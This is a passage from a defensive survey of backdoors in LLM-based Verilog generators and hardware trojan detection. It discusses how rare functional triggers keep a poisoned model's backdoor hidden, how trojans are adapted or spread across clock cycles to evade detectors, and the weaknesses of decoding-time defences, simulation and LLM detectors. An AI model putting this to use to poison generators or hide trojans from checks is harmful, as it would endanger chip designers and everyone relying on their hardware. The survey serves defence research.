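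Yang and colleagues reply that functional triggers are impractical because changing a functional requirement could make the code fail its tests. They also repeat the objection described earlier, that a functional trigger rare enough to avoid accidental activation would reach few victims.

The argument about failed tests applies only when someone edits a request, for instance by adding "32-bit" to it. In a poisoning attack on an honest engineer, nobody edits the request, so the attack works only if the engineer happens to write the trigger. Engineers always write functional terms, but many may never write "security".

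The objection about rarity is stronger, but it applies mainly to an attacker who wants as many victims as possible. An attacker interested in one kind of circuit, such as an encryption core with a certain interface, could use its usual description as the trigger. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a backdoor of this type in models that use software tools. It activates when a request contains a combination of up to five ordinary technical terms, in any order. Longer combinations make accidental activation less likely.

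Yang and colleagues accept that such attacks are possible. They call SCD a first line of defence and recommend following it with simulation, formal verification and a search for hardware trojans.

### Whether an ordinary API is enough

Yang and colleagues assume that the user can access the model only through an application programming interface (API), through which software sends requests to the model, but can also change how the model chooses its tokens. Ordinary commercial APIs rarely let users change token selection. They usually return finished text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. At every step, SCD needs the scores of the entire vocabulary for both versions of the request, and it has to make the model continue from the token SCD has chosen.

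The method therefore suits companies that run a model on their own computers. Rezakhani and colleagues point out that confidentiality, cost and delays can keep chip designers from using the leading cloud models. They may instead use smaller models that someone else has fine-tuned, which exposes them to backdoors of this kind.

SCD runs the generator twice for each token, but the extra computation was acceptable. With some optimisation, a model with 7 billion parameters generated 512 tokens in about 1.5 seconds on one graphics card, and the extraction took at most another 0.2 seconds.

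A company that has a second model it trusts could try *CleanGen* (2024), an earlier defence that also works while the model is writing. If the suspect model assigns a token a much higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen replaces it with the trusted model's choice. Because CleanGen examines tokens one at a time, a large change to a single score would stand out. It might also catch functional triggers, since the trusted model has not learned them.

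*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that CleanGen reduced the attack success rate to zero for three attacks on the general-purpose model Llama 2. It notes that this result depends on having a trusted model suited to the task and access to token probabilities. In chip design, a weaker trusted model might also replace correct Verilog that it would not have generated. Yang and colleagues did not include CleanGen in their comparison.

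Someone with only an ordinary API could still run the extractor locally and send the model only the reduced request, which is equivalent to setting w to 0. Yang and colleagues write that discarding all the other wording makes the code worse, but they report no separate test of this. Their results at β = 3, where the reduced request probably dominates, suggest that the code would be only slightly worse. DeepSeek-Coder-7B's pass@1 on VerilogEval was 42 per cent with or without the defence, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's was 44 per cent with it and 46 per cent without. Against triggers like these three, an engineer might get much of the same protection by leaving words such as "security" out of the request.

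## Checking the design itself before fabrication

None of the defences for code generators stops every faulty circuit, so a company still has to check the designs. Each check compares a design with a reference, such as another description of the circuit, a list of expected outputs or a reviewer's idea of what the circuit should do. A check can find a fault only if the fault makes the design differ from that reference.

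### What equivalence checking proves

To compare the RTL code with the netlist, a typical equivalence checker works in three steps:

1. It pairs every flip-flop and output in the RTL code with its counterpart in the netlist.
2. For each pair, it feeds the two computed values into an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only when they differ.
3. A solver looks for an input that makes the XOR gate output 1. It either finds one, which shows the engineer where the descriptions disagree, or proves that none exists.

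The solver analyses the logic instead of trying values one by one, so it detects a trojan triggered by a single 64-bit value as readily as a plainly wrong gate. If a corrupted synthesis tool or a learned optimiser adds such a trojan to the netlist, the check will expose it. The company must run the check on the same netlist that it sends to the factory, and should get the checker from a different supplier.

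The proof covers logical values only, so a netlist that is slower or uses more power can pass. The check may also accept any behaviour that the RTL code leaves open. For example, designers sometimes let the synthesis tool decide what happens in a spare state, such as the fourth state of the small pattern detector. *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (2021) presents a way to find trojans that exploit such gaps. The method needs no golden reference and uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknown values instead of particular ones.

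A poisoned code generator is harder to detect because the RTL code already contains the trojan, so the netlist will match the RTL. The only earlier description of the design is the engineer's request in English, which a solver cannot use as a golden reference.

For a standard algorithm such as AES encryption, engineers can compare the design's output with that of a published implementation. For a new design, someone would have to write a second version, which is much of the work the generator was meant to save. A second language model could write it, but that model may have been trained on the same poisoned repositories.

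### The odds of hitting a trigger in simulation

*Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that functional tests rarely look for unintended behaviour. In simulation, these tests reveal a trojan only if one of them happens to activate the circuit trigger.

If the trigger is one of n equally likely values, the chance of hitting it at least once in k random tests is:

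chance of a hit = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^k

| Circuit trigger | Possible values | Chance in 1,000 tests | Chance in a billion tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One address in a small memory | 256 | 98% | Practically certain |
| Three particular bytes in a row | 16.8 million | 0.006% | Practically certain |
| One 64-bit value | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | About 5 in 10¹⁷ | About 5 in 100 billion |

The first row matches the altered memory in the RTL-Breaker experiment. An attacker can reach the last row with little extra code by comparing a wider signal.

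Researchers sometimes cite a failed random search as evidence that a trojan is well hidden. In *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026), between 50,000 and 100,000 random inputs never activated a trojan planted in a circuit that runs a small language model. Even 100,000 failed tests only suggest that the chance of a random input activating the trojan is below about 3 in 100,000. A search of that size would also usually miss the three-byte trigger in the table, but a billion tests would find it.

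Engineers also write tests for special cases, such as the largest and smallest values, but an attacker can avoid those cases. Even accidental faults often go undetected. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5 per cent of respondents who design chips reported that their first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4 per cent in 2024. Some of the failures involved firmware, power or timing, but errors in the logic remained a major cause, even though the study found that verification takes about half of all project time.

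### Looking for logic the tests never reached

If the trigger never occurred during the tests, a coverage report may list the statement that delivers the payload among those that never ran. Designs without a backdoor also contain code that seldom runs, such as error handling, so an engineer has to judge each entry.

Researchers have built trojan detectors on this idea. One flags logic that never affected an output during the tests, and another, VeriTrust, looks for states that the tests did not cover. Other researchers then designed trojans to evade them. Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2023) recount in *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* that an attacker can design a trojan so that ordinary tests exercise its logic without completing the trigger. Spreading the trigger over many clock cycles defeats both VeriTrust and FANCI, the rule-based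 detector mentioned earlier.

Coverage can also guide the choice of new tests. Paria and colleagues used fuzzing, which keeps the inputs that reach new parts of a design and varies them. Suppose a trojan moves to a new state after each correct byte of a three-byte trigger. A fuzzer that detects the new states could find the bytes one at a time, in about 768 attempts on average instead of 16.8 million. But this doesn't help with a trigger that compares all 64 bits at once.

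### Proving stated properties

Formal verification can find the 64-bit trigger. If an engineer states a property such as "the key never reaches an output pin", the solver can work out the trigger value from the comparison in the code.

Formal verification checks only the properties that somebody has stated. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) points out that properties also take a lot of work to write and maintain, and that a failed proof may not show which gates are responsible.

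Two common forms of formal verification have further gaps. A bounded proof that covers 50 clock cycles will miss a trojan that waits for a counter to reach 65,536, unless the proof can start with the counter almost full. Information-flow tracking checks whether a secret can reach an output of the circuit, but it does not detect a key leaking through the chip's power consumption.

Engineers can save some effort by reusing security properties from one processor on another. *Translating Common Security Assertions Across Processor Designs* (2025) reports that properties carried over between RISC-V processors caught all the AI-written trojans in its simulations. But simulation reveals a violation only if a test triggers the forbidden behaviour, so this result also depended on having tests that activated the trojans.

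### Comparing a circuit with itself

Duque Antón and colleagues need neither a golden reference nor properties written for the particular design. Their method is for accelerators in which each result depends only on the current input, as in many encryption circuits. It compares two copies of the same design:

1. The solver gives both copies the same inputs but may start each one in any internal state. A trojan's counter could be full in one copy and empty in the other.
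2. It tries to prove that the inputs determine every value they reach, whatever state each copy started in.
3. If the copies differ, some part of the circuit depends on the past. An engineer then checks whether it has an innocent explanation.
4. A separate check lists any signals that the inputs never reach, since a trojan could hide there too.

The length of the trigger sequence does not matter, because the solver can start at the point where the sequence is already complete.

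The researchers tested 28 infected encryption circuits from the Trust-Hub collection and found the trojan in every one. Some leaked the key through power consumption or radio signals, but the method could still find them because they used registers that behaved differently after the trigger occurred. Each proof took between one and three seconds. The method raised no false alarms on the clean AES circuits and only two on the clean RSA circuits.

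This method would probably be a good defence against the counter-based trojans that Pilato and colleagues added to accelerators through a high-level synthesis tool. It would do little against the payloads in the code-generator experiments, because a slow adder is equally slow in both copies, and a trojan that reacts to a single input value, regardless of earlier inputs, behaves the same in both. Duque Antón and colleagues left three trojans of this single-input kind out of their test because other methods can find them. The method also does not suit memories, buffers and arbiters, whose behaviour is supposed to depend on earlier inputs.

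### Human review

A reviewer can compare the code with the circuit's purpose, which a solver cannot do unless somebody writes that purpose down. But reviewers miss things too. *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018) describes a competition in which 54 teams spent three months looking for bugs planted in processor code, using simulation and reading the code. The bugs included at least one that no team found. These teams knew that the code contained bugs, whereas a reviewer in a chip company usually has no reason to suspect sabotage.

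An attacker can also make malicious code harder for a reviewer to find. Krieg (2023), in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, expects a competent attacker to copy the original coding style and naming scheme and to add as little code as possible. A poisoned generator may match the style automatically, because it writes both the faulty and the sound parts.

### Payloads that change no output

Some payloads leave every output correct, such as the slow adder and Yang and colleagues' hidden copy of an input signal in the code-generator experiments. The table assumes that the RTL code already contains the fault.

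| Check | Fault on one 64-bit value | Slow adder | Hidden copy of an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | Almost never finds it | No | No |
| Coverage report | May list it as untested | No | No |
| Formal proof | Yes, if a property covers it | No | No |
| Equivalence with the netlist | No | No | No |
| Timing analysis | No | Yes, if it slows the chip | No |
| Lint | Unlikely | No | Probably |
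| Human review | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

Lint tools search code for questionable constructs, such as a signal that is never used. A company could also search all generated code for the instruction that protects the hidden copy from deletion and ask why it is there, though engineers sometimes have good reasons to use it. If engineers remove the instruction, ordinary optimisation should delete the copy. Yang and colleagues leave checks during synthesis to future work.

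The slow adder is harder to detect because it passes timing analysis whenever it meets the speed target. To notice the lost speed, an engineer has to know that a faster adder was possible. They could have the synthesis tool build its own adder and compare the two, but this becomes impractical for a large, unfamiliar circuit.

### Language models as trojan detectors

GNN4TJ, the learned detector with the backdoors described earlier, turns the circuit into a graph before checking it. Many newer detectors use language models to read the RTL code directly.

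The 2024 TrojanWhisper study was an early test of this approach. Faruque and colleagues used 14 infected designs, all variants of just three circuits, with 52, 430 and 768 lines of code. The test included no clean designs, so false alarms could appear only as extra trojans reported in infected ones.

The models were also better at detecting a trojan than at locating it. Only 32 per cent of the lines that GPT-4o marked as payload were actually payload, and this fell to 20 per cent after the researchers disguised the code. Checking a disguised design with GPT-4o took six seconds and cost less than a cent. At that price, a company could check all 20,392 modules in the DeepV library for about $160.

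TrojanLoC, from December 2025, used far more data. Xiao and colleagues took about 4,000 clean designs from VeriGen's collection and used GPT-4.1 to add trojans, producing more than 17,000 infected versions. The 4,407 test modules averaged about 113 lines, and a fifth of them were clean. A language model trained on Verilog converts each module into a list of numbers, which a small classifier uses to label the module as clean or infected.

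TrojanLoC missed about 1 per cent of the infected modules, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4o. Xiao and colleagues do not state how many clean modules it wrongly flagged, but their other scores imply a rate of roughly 4 to 9 per cent, depending on the version, which is no better than GPT-4o's. Another detector in the comparison, TrojanSAINT, labels individual gates. Xiao and colleagues counted a module as infected if TrojanSAINT labelled any of its gates suspicious, and by that rule it appears to have flagged more than half of the clean modules.

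A false-alarm rate of 4 per cent may be tolerable. If a company checks 1,000 modules and one is infected, it will have to review about 40 clean modules, or around 4,600 lines of code, to find it. TrojanLoC can also rank lines by how suspicious they look, and the real trojan lines usually ranked in the top 3 to 5 per cent. For DeepV's whole library, however, a 4 per cent false-alarm rate would mean about 800 false alarms.

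TrojanLoC may not do as well in practice, because its training and test sets may have contained versions of the same design. Each clean design had four infected versions, and Xiao and colleagues do not say that they kept all versions of a design in the same set. The study of Trust-Hub circuits described earlier found that mixing versions across the two sets can greatly inflate a detector's score.

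The other reason is that GPT-4.1 had rewritten all the infected modules but none of the clean ones. The researchers removed telltale comments and names, but the detector could still have learned to recognise GPT-4.1's coding style. A detector that relied on style might flag everything a code generator writes.

### Known trojans and adapted ones

A 2025 contest run by the EDA company Cadence shows how much trojan detection depends on knowing what to look for. Teams had to find ten known types of trojan in netlists, and the final test had 40 infected netlists and 20 clean ones. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) reports that the top five teams classified only 70 per cent of the clean netlists correctly, raising false alarms on the rest.

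Their own detector, LoRD, searches for patterns typical of the ten types, such as a chain of flip-flops that scrambles a key. It contains no learned model. LoRD cleared 19 of the 20 clean netlists and processed all 60 in under a minute. It also located the trojan gates much more precisely than a language model the researchers trained on the contest's examples. But an attacker who invents a new type of trojan may evade LoRD entirely.

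The public test circuits are weak substitutes for real attacks. *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* (Shakya, He and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of infected circuits for comparing detection methods. Krieg examined 83 designs in the Trust-Hub collection and concluded that only three were effective hardware trojans. Many contained malicious code that a synthesis tool cannot turn into hardware. One infected AES design came with five extra source files that a buyer would notice at once. A learned detector might rely on similar clues, although they do not help the two-copy proof.

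Sreekumar and colleagues found in TrojanGYM that trojans adapted to a detector can evade it up to about two-thirds of the time.

Industrial tools have similar limits. *An Automated Pre-Silicon IP Trustworthiness Assessment for Hardware Assurance* describes a test of one such tool on 90 designs with 100 to 100,000 flip-flops. The tool raised very few false alarms but missed some trojans, and it cannot prove that a design has none.

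### A language model that runs the checks

A language model can also choose and run conventional checks. *VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, July 2026) connects one to open-source tools for synthesis, simulation and formal verification. The researchers demonstrated it on one small AES component, in which they had planted a trojan that leaks the key through a status light after receiving three particular bytes.

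The synthesis report showed seven flip-flops that the component did not need. VeriChat then wrote a simulation test containing the exact trigger bytes, and the test activated the trojan. A model that can read the trigger in the code has a big advantage over random testing, which has to guess it. For such a model, a 64-bit trigger would be no harder to find than a three-byte one.

Finally, on its third attempt, VeriChat wrote a suitable property, requiring the light to stay off after those bytes, and the solver found a violation. The solver reported the failure at step 1, too early for the three bytes to have arrived, so it probably started from a state in which the trojan was already active. The simulation is better evidence that the bytes activated the trojan.

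The trojan in the demonstration was also easy to detect. The code contained a signal called "trojan_armed", and the component had no obvious need for a status light. The seven extra flip-flops stood out because engineers know how many this component should contain, which nobody would know for a newly invented circuit. Saha and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate or a test on a larger set of trojans.

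Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8 per cent of 604 survey participants used AI in their checks beyond pilot projects, though only 9 per cent had integrated it broadly. A checking tool based on machine learning can itself be poisoned, so it should not replace conventional checks. Paria and colleagues treated a language model's findings as leads to be confirmed by simulation or formal proof. This filters out false alarms but does not catch a trojan that the model overlooks.

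### No tests on poisoned generators

No study of these detectors reports testing them on code from a poisoned generator. Their test trojans came from researchers, public collections or models told to write them. The judge in the RTLGuard experiment examined code from poisoned generators, but only to measure the attack and the repair.

The results may not carry over to generated code, which contains many accidental mistakes that a detector could confuse with trojans. A payload such as the slow adder also looks like ordinary code. Researchers could test this by running a detector on code from the generators that Yang and colleagues backdoored, using the same requests with and without the trigger word.

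### What inspection after manufacture can add

Once the factory has made the chips, engineers can photograph their circuitry with an electron microscope and compare it with the layout. This comparison can reveal changes made at the factory, but not a trojan that a code generator wrote, because that trojan is in the layout too. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* builds on a public set of such microscope images of four chips made with progressively smaller features.

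Comparing power measurements between chips has a similar weakness. *COVERT* (2026) mentions a method that groups chips by their power consumption and picks out suspicious ones without a golden reference. This method would miss a trojan that was already in the RTL code, because every chip would contain it and none would stand out.

Engineers can compare a chip with itself over time. If the chip slows down or uses more power after a fixed number of operations, it may contain a counter-based trojan like those of Pilato and colleagues.

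Finished chips also run tests much faster than simulators do. At a billion random tests per second, a chip would produce the three-byte trigger in about 17 milliseconds on average, but the 64-bit value would still take nearly 600 years.

Finding a trojan at this stage is expensive, but there may still be time to remove it. Most respondents to the Siemens survey needed several manufactured versions before production, so a company that found a trojan in the first version could remove it from the next.

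## Recording where data, models and designs came from

A company that finds a trojan in one design needs to know who or what put it there and which of its other designs might contain it. It can find out only if somebody has recorded who trained each code generator, on what data, and which modules it produced. Engineers call this history provenance. Rezakhani and colleagues compare a generator of unknown provenance to a circuit block bought from another firm, a risk chip companies have faced for much longer.

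### The ancestry of one Verilog model

Wei, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoder*, describe a public Verilog generator with an ancestry that is fairly easy to trace:

1. **Collected code.** Thakur, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Automated Verilog RTL Code Generation*, gathered about 50,000 Verilog files from a snapshot of GitHub. They added text from 70 textbooks, which they had downloaded from an online library they do not name. This became the training data for VeriGen.
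2. **Rewritten code.** Cui, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *OriGen*, started from VeriGen's collection and that of StarCoder2, a general code model. The commercial model Claude 3 Haiku described each circuit in English, then wrote new code from the description. The new code replaced the original.
3. **Tested code.** Wei and colleagues had another commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, write a test for each OriGen example and revise the code, the test or both until the code passed. This produced 125,777 examples.
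4. **Base model.** They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on these examples.
5. **Design.** An engineer downloads the resulting checkpoint (the file of trained parameters), asks it for a module and puts the module into a chip.

Other datasets also draw on VeriGen's collection. For *RTLCoder*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write design problems and their solutions, and prompted it with VeriGen's code for some of the problems. *DeepRTL2* (2025) adds RTLCoder's examples and two other public datasets to its own data. A file uploaded to GitHub years ago could therefore influence a model whose developers never collected it.

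### Where the record breaks off

| Stage | What the developers published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub files | The search method and filters | The repository, author and version of each file |
| Textbooks | The number of books | The titles and the name of the library |
| OriGen's rewriting | The model's name and the instructions for descriptions | A link from each new example to the original file |
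| Base model | The parameters | The training data |
| Finished design | Nothing, unless the company keeps a log | The generator and request behind each module |

The public copy of VeriGen's GitHub data has only one column, the code. Some files name their author in a comment at the top, but Cui and colleagues deleted all comments before the rewriting, which removed these names too.

The public copy also doesn't seem to be the exact data that Thakur and colleagues used. They trained only on files under 20,000 characters, while the public copy has entries of up to about a million. They write that they removed near-duplicates, but the dataset's description, *VeriGen*, mentions only removing exact duplicates. The description also gives two different licences and warns that the code may be vulnerable.

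Later accounts introduce mistakes. Wei and colleagues say OriGen's rewriting model was Claude 3.5, when it was Claude 3 Haiku. The survey *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* lists VeriCoder's base model as Qwen2.5-Coder, but Wei and colleagues name Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. A company relying on the survey would waste time on VeriCoder if somebody found a backdoor in Qwen2.5-Coder, and would overlook VeriCoder if the backdoor were in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

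VeriCoder is still better documented than many models. The survey found 34 Verilog generators, 19 of them with public parameters, but the training data for such models may not be public. Anyone can download CodeV, for example, but not the 165,000 examples it was trained on.

Some newer datasets make tracing harder. *OpenRTLSet* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) combines about 102,000 modules from GitHub with 29,000 translated from other languages, and a translated module no longer matches the file it came from. By contrast, *VerilogDB* (2025), the collection behind the DeepV generator, records each repository's author and licence.

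Without good records of where code came from, developers rely on indirect signs that it can be trusted, such as popularity. *RTL++* (2025) ranked GitHub repositories by stars, on the assumption that popular code is reliable. But people can buy stars, and a popular repository can accept a bad contribution. The SafeTune experiment, which tested a defence against poisoning, took its clean examples from RTL++, so it also relied on data chosen partly by popularity.

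### Whether poison would survive the rewriting

If the GitHub files had included the serial transmitter with the hidden counter from the earlier example, VeriGen's filters would have let it through, because they check only a file's size, whether it is a duplicate and whether it contains a complete module.

OriGen's rewriting might have stopped this attack. If Claude left the counter out of its description, the new code would probably not contain one. If Claude described the counter, the training example would link the fault to an explicit request for it, which is much less dangerous than a hidden link to a harmless word. This protection is accidental, though, and Cui and colleagues did not test it. The rewriting also makes the developer dependent on the commercial model, which now writes all the code.

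The tests in VeriCoder offer less protection. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a circuit should output 1 only when all three of its inputs are 1. OriGen's version compiled but sent the simulator into an endless loop, which the new test exposed. However, the test tries only one of the eight possible input combinations, all 1s, so a circuit that always output 1 would have passed.

### Hashes and signatures

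A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash when a modern method is used. If a developer publishes a hash for every training file, others can check that they have the same data.

A hash doesn't show who published the file, which is the purpose of a digital signature. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of Model Signing, a tool that signs trained models in four steps:

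1. The tool computes a hash for every file that belongs to the model.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in one document, the manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest, either with a secret key or with a short-lived certificate tied to an account such as a work email address.
4. The user's computer calculates the hashes again, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

A valid signature proves that the files are the ones the signer released. Checking it would reveal whether an attacker had broken into a download site and replaced a model with a backdoored copy. The user must know whose signature to expect, because an attacker can also sign a model under their own name.

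The signature does not prove that the model is harmless. A supplier who poisons a generator can still sign it, and the insider who hid manufacturing defects would have submitted properly signed layouts. A signed entry in a reference library can also contain a trojan.

Hashes also help after an attack is discovered. If a GitHub file turns out to be malicious, a developer who has kept hashes of the training files can check whether that exact file was among them. OriGen's rewritten examples would not match the original file's hash, so each one would need to be stored with the hash of its source file.

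### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. SPDX and CycloneDX are two common formats for software, and both now cover AI. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, can record which dataset a model was trained on. CycloneDX has had fields for machine-learning models since 2023 and can list the components an item was derived from.

For VeriCoder, such a file would list the Qwen base model, the OriGen and VeriGen datasets, StarCoder2's collection and the two commercial models that rewrote the examples, each with its version and, where possible, a hash. A company that kept files like this for all its tools could find every model descended from a poisoned dataset by searching them once.

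The file shows only what the supplier has stated. A supplier can deliberately leave out a dataset or unknowingly repeat a mistake, such as the confusion over Claude 3.5. A signature on the file shows who made the statement, which may matter in a contract dispute, but not whether the statement is true.

In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a framework for hardware bills of materials, which gives buyers and sellers a common way to describe a product's physical components. It helps a buyer find every device with a part from a certain manufacturer. But a whole chip may be a single entry, and the list would not normally show which AI model wrote a module inside the chip.

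A chip company could keep a more detailed internal list, recording each module's generator version, the engineer's request, any retrieved examples and the reviewer's name. If the company later learned that a generator had a backdoor, it could look up every module that generator had written. The list needs no new technology, but the company has to start it before anything goes wrong.

### Logged and repeatable training

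A bill of materials is easier to believe if someone else can repeat the training. The RTLCoder release includes the training examples, the programs that produced them, the training code and the finished models. Training required only four consumer graphics cards, so a chip company could easily retrain the model from the same base and compare the result with the published one.

Ideally, the company would compare the hash of the downloaded model with that of the retrained one. But graphics cards may add numbers in a different order on each run, and the tiny rounding differences change the final parameters. To get identical results, the company needs to use the same software, hardware settings and random numbers, which the developer must have logged. Otherwise it can compare only how the two models behave, and might miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger. The simplest solution is to discard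 the download and use the retrained model.

Retraining the model on the published examples protects against a supplier who secretly used additional examples or altered the model after training. It does not help if the published examples are poisoned, because the new model will learn the same backdoor.

Developers cannot exactly reproduce the output of commercial models. RTLCoder collected five GPT-3.5 solutions to each problem and discarded those with syntax errors. Asking again would give different answers, and OpenAI could withdraw the model at any time. Developers therefore need to save the model's output as well as their prompts.

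The log must also cover small decisions. Before training, RTLCoder removed examples that closely resembled benchmark tasks, so someone who trained on the whole published dataset might get a different model.

### Watermarks in generated code

The records described so far are separate from the design, so a module can lose its history when somebody copies it into another project. A watermark is part of the code. *RTLMarker* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a watermark for generated Verilog intended mainly to prove ownership, although the paper also mentions tracing insecure code.

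The method has 15 ways of rewriting code, such as changing a binary number to hexadecimal, swapping the order of two conditions or adding redundant logic. One neural network chooses which to apply to a module, and an ordinary program makes the changes. A second network estimates whether a piece of code contains the watermark.

In tests with three generators on two benchmarks, the detector found the watermark in 88 to 93 per cent of marked modules and wrongly reported it in at most 4 per cent of unmarked modules. These figures may be too favourable. Language models wrote all the marked modules and people wrote all the unmarked ones, so the detector may have learned partly to recognise machine-written code. Unmarked code from the same generators would have been a better comparison.

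Renaming every variable reduced the watermark's detection rate to 83 per cent on one benchmark and 71 per cent on the other, where false alarms rose to almost 10 per cent. Wang, Chang and colleagues did not test a complete rewrite by another language model, which would probably remove much more of the watermark.

Synthesis removes most changes to code style, so RTLMarker uses a different kind of mark for the netlist. In the published example, the module has an extra signal called "watermark_trigger". When that signal is 1, the circuit combines its normal output with a fixed 8-bit value that stands for the model and its developer. The tool found these marks in 53 to 57 per cent of netlists on one benchmark and only 19 to 26 per cent on the other, with no false alarms.

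This netlist mark is built like a hardware trojan, with dormant logic that changes the output when a special signal arrives. A trojan detector ought to flag it, and engineers used to ignoring such alarms might also ignore a real trojan. If the rest of the chip holds the signal permanently at 0, an ordinary synthesis tool would probably delete the mark. Eight bits also allow only 256 values, too few to identify many models and developers.

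Watermarks could help a little in tracing a fault. If a faulty module has no recorded history, a watermark might show which generator wrote it, and the company could then check other modules from that generator. The watermark would not show whether the fault came from poisoned data, an ordinary mistake or a later edit. Somebody could also add a competitor's watermark to faulty code. For a company's own designs, a log of what each generator wrote is simpler and more reliable.

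### Which attacks the records would expose

| What the attacker does | Signature on the model | Repeated training | Record of who supplied each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a model on a download site | Exposes the swap | May expose it | No help |
| Secretly trains on extra poisoned examples | No help | May expose it | No help |
| Uploads poisoned Verilog to GitHub | No help | Reproduces the backdoor | Helps to find the contributor's other files |
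| Submits poisoned layouts as an employee | No help | Reproduces the backdoor | Helps to find the employee's other layouts |

Voting among hotspot detectors depends on a record of who supplied each example, though that record alone does not stop the last two attacks. The record may also be the quickest way to list the examples a model should unlearn.

### What official guidance asks for

Most official guidance on this subject is voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a new edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025. It defines the main kinds of poisoning, including backdoor and clean-label attacks, and describes defences and their limits. For large datasets collected from the web, it suggests that publishers provide hashes and users check them.

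In May 2025, US agencies and partners from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued *AI Data Security*. It recommends that organisations use reliable sources, track where data came from, check hashes when they store or move data, and use digital signatures to authenticate changes. Under this advice, VeriGen's data would need a recorded source for each file. The guidance covers AI in general and, like CISA's hardware framework, is voluntary for chip designers.

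Two European laws do impose duties, but neither would produce a full history of a Verilog generator:

- The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will require makers of most software and hardware products sold in the EU to draw up a software bill of materials. The main obligations start in December 2027. The list must cover at least the product's direct software components, but the law does not ask for the training data of a model inside the product.
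- The AI Act has required suppliers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025. Suppliers of older models, such as Qwen2.5, have until August 2027. A summary does not identify individual files, and a developer who only fine-tunes such a model with a modest amount of computation does not normally take on the original supplier's duties.

None of the sources consulted here describes a 2026 rule or standard requiring makers of learned chip design tools to document their training data, though one may exist. RTLMarker is only a research proposal. The survey of Verilog generators also recommends provenance tracking, but to distinguish legitimate reuse from theft rather than to find poisoned examples.

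### Use by chip companies

Nvidia is the clearest example of a chip company using any of these tools. Since March 2025, it has used OpenSSF's method to sign the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. Signing protects Nvidia's customers from altered copies, but does not show whether Nvidia or any other company checks the origins of the models that help design its own chips.

Chip companies may keep such records privately, since they rarely publish details of their design process. But if a company uses a model that another party fine-tuned, its records will lack any information that party did not record.
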